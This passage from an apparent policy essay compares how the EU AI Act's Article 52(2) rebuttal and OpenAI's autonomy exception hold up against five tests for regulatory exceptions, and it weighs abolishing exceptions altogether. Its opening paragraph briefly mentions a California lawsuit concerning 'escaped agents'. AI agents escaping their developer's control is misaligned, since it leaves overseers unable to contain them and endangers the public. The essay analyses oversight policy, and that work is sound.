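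The suit that followed on 16 November alleges that OpenAI failed to follow "its own internal policies". This allegation resembles the Midas Project's complaint, but the suit concerns the escaped agents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

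Nine months after the release, no court or regulator had publicly said which reading of the framework was right. A developer that plans to rely on a similar reading has little reason to expect a quick answer.

### Tests for a sound exception

These cases suggest five tests. A verifier should be able to check the ground. The company that wants the exception should have to prove that it qualifies. Each use should leave a record. There should be a cap on how many cases can use it, and each grant should have an expiry date. Article 52(2) does better on them than OpenAI's autonomy exception, though not on all of them:

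| Test | Article 52(2) | OpenAI's autonomy exception |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable ground | Partly; the Commission can test a finished model but not one still in training | No robust test in February 2026 |
| Burden of proof | On the provider | In effect, on OpenAI's critics |
| Record of each use | Held by the Commission, which needn't publish it | A note in the system card |
| Cap | None beyond the word "exceptionally" | None |
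| Expiry date | None, though the Commission can designate the model later | None |

The Commission could fix most of the gaps in Article 52(2) through its own practice. It could accept a rebuttal only after testing the finished model, and it could publish the provider's name and a summary of the reasons. It could also let each acceptance lapse after, say, six months or when the provider significantly updates the model. An expiry date is especially useful for AI because customers can make a model more capable after release by giving it tools or more time to reason.

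A cap is the most awkward of the five. If the Commission accepted at most five rebuttals a year, a sixth harmless model would be refused an exemption only because its rebuttal came late. But without a cap, so many cases can qualify for an exception that the rule has little effect, as happened with the special finning permits in Spain. As a compromise, exceeding the cap could trigger a review instead of blocking further rebuttals. If more than a tenth of the models above the threshold were exempted under Article 52(2), the Commission would have to review the exception, and perhaps the threshold too, since so many successful rebuttals would suggest that 10^25 was catching the wrong models.

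OpenAI's exception needs more extensive changes. OpenAI would first have to choose a test of autonomy and a passing score, ideally with outside evaluators and before it had a model that needed the exception. Until then, a model with a High cyber rating would count as autonomous. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to add the safeguards in February or keep GPT-5.3-Codex out of large-scale internal use. The delay might have been costly, and perhaps unnecessary for that model. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to develop a good test quickly, whereas under OpenAI's own reading, a good test could only remove the exception.

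### The case for having none

One could go further and abolish exceptions altogether, as the EU eventually did with its finning permits. Each exception adds a fact for the verifier to check and a definition for developers to dispute. Companies with good lawyers will probably use exceptions the most, while a small harmless developer may not know that it qualifies. Exceptions also lead to requests for more exceptions, as the dogfish rule did in California.

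Regulators can also give harmless developers lighter duties instead of exempting them. California already does this to some extent. Small frontier developers there still have to publish a transparency report, so the state at least learns that they exist and have released a model, which it would not learn under a full exemption.

Rules without exceptions work best when compliance takes little effort. A developer that has already calculated a model's training compute can easily report it, so even a university or an open-source project could reasonably do so. A duty to pause development, by contrast, could cost a company billions or end its business. If that duty has no exceptions, a regulator may hesitate to enforce it, or the company may find an ambiguity in the rule when it first applies. Either would in effect create an unwritten exception with no agreed grounds or expiry date.
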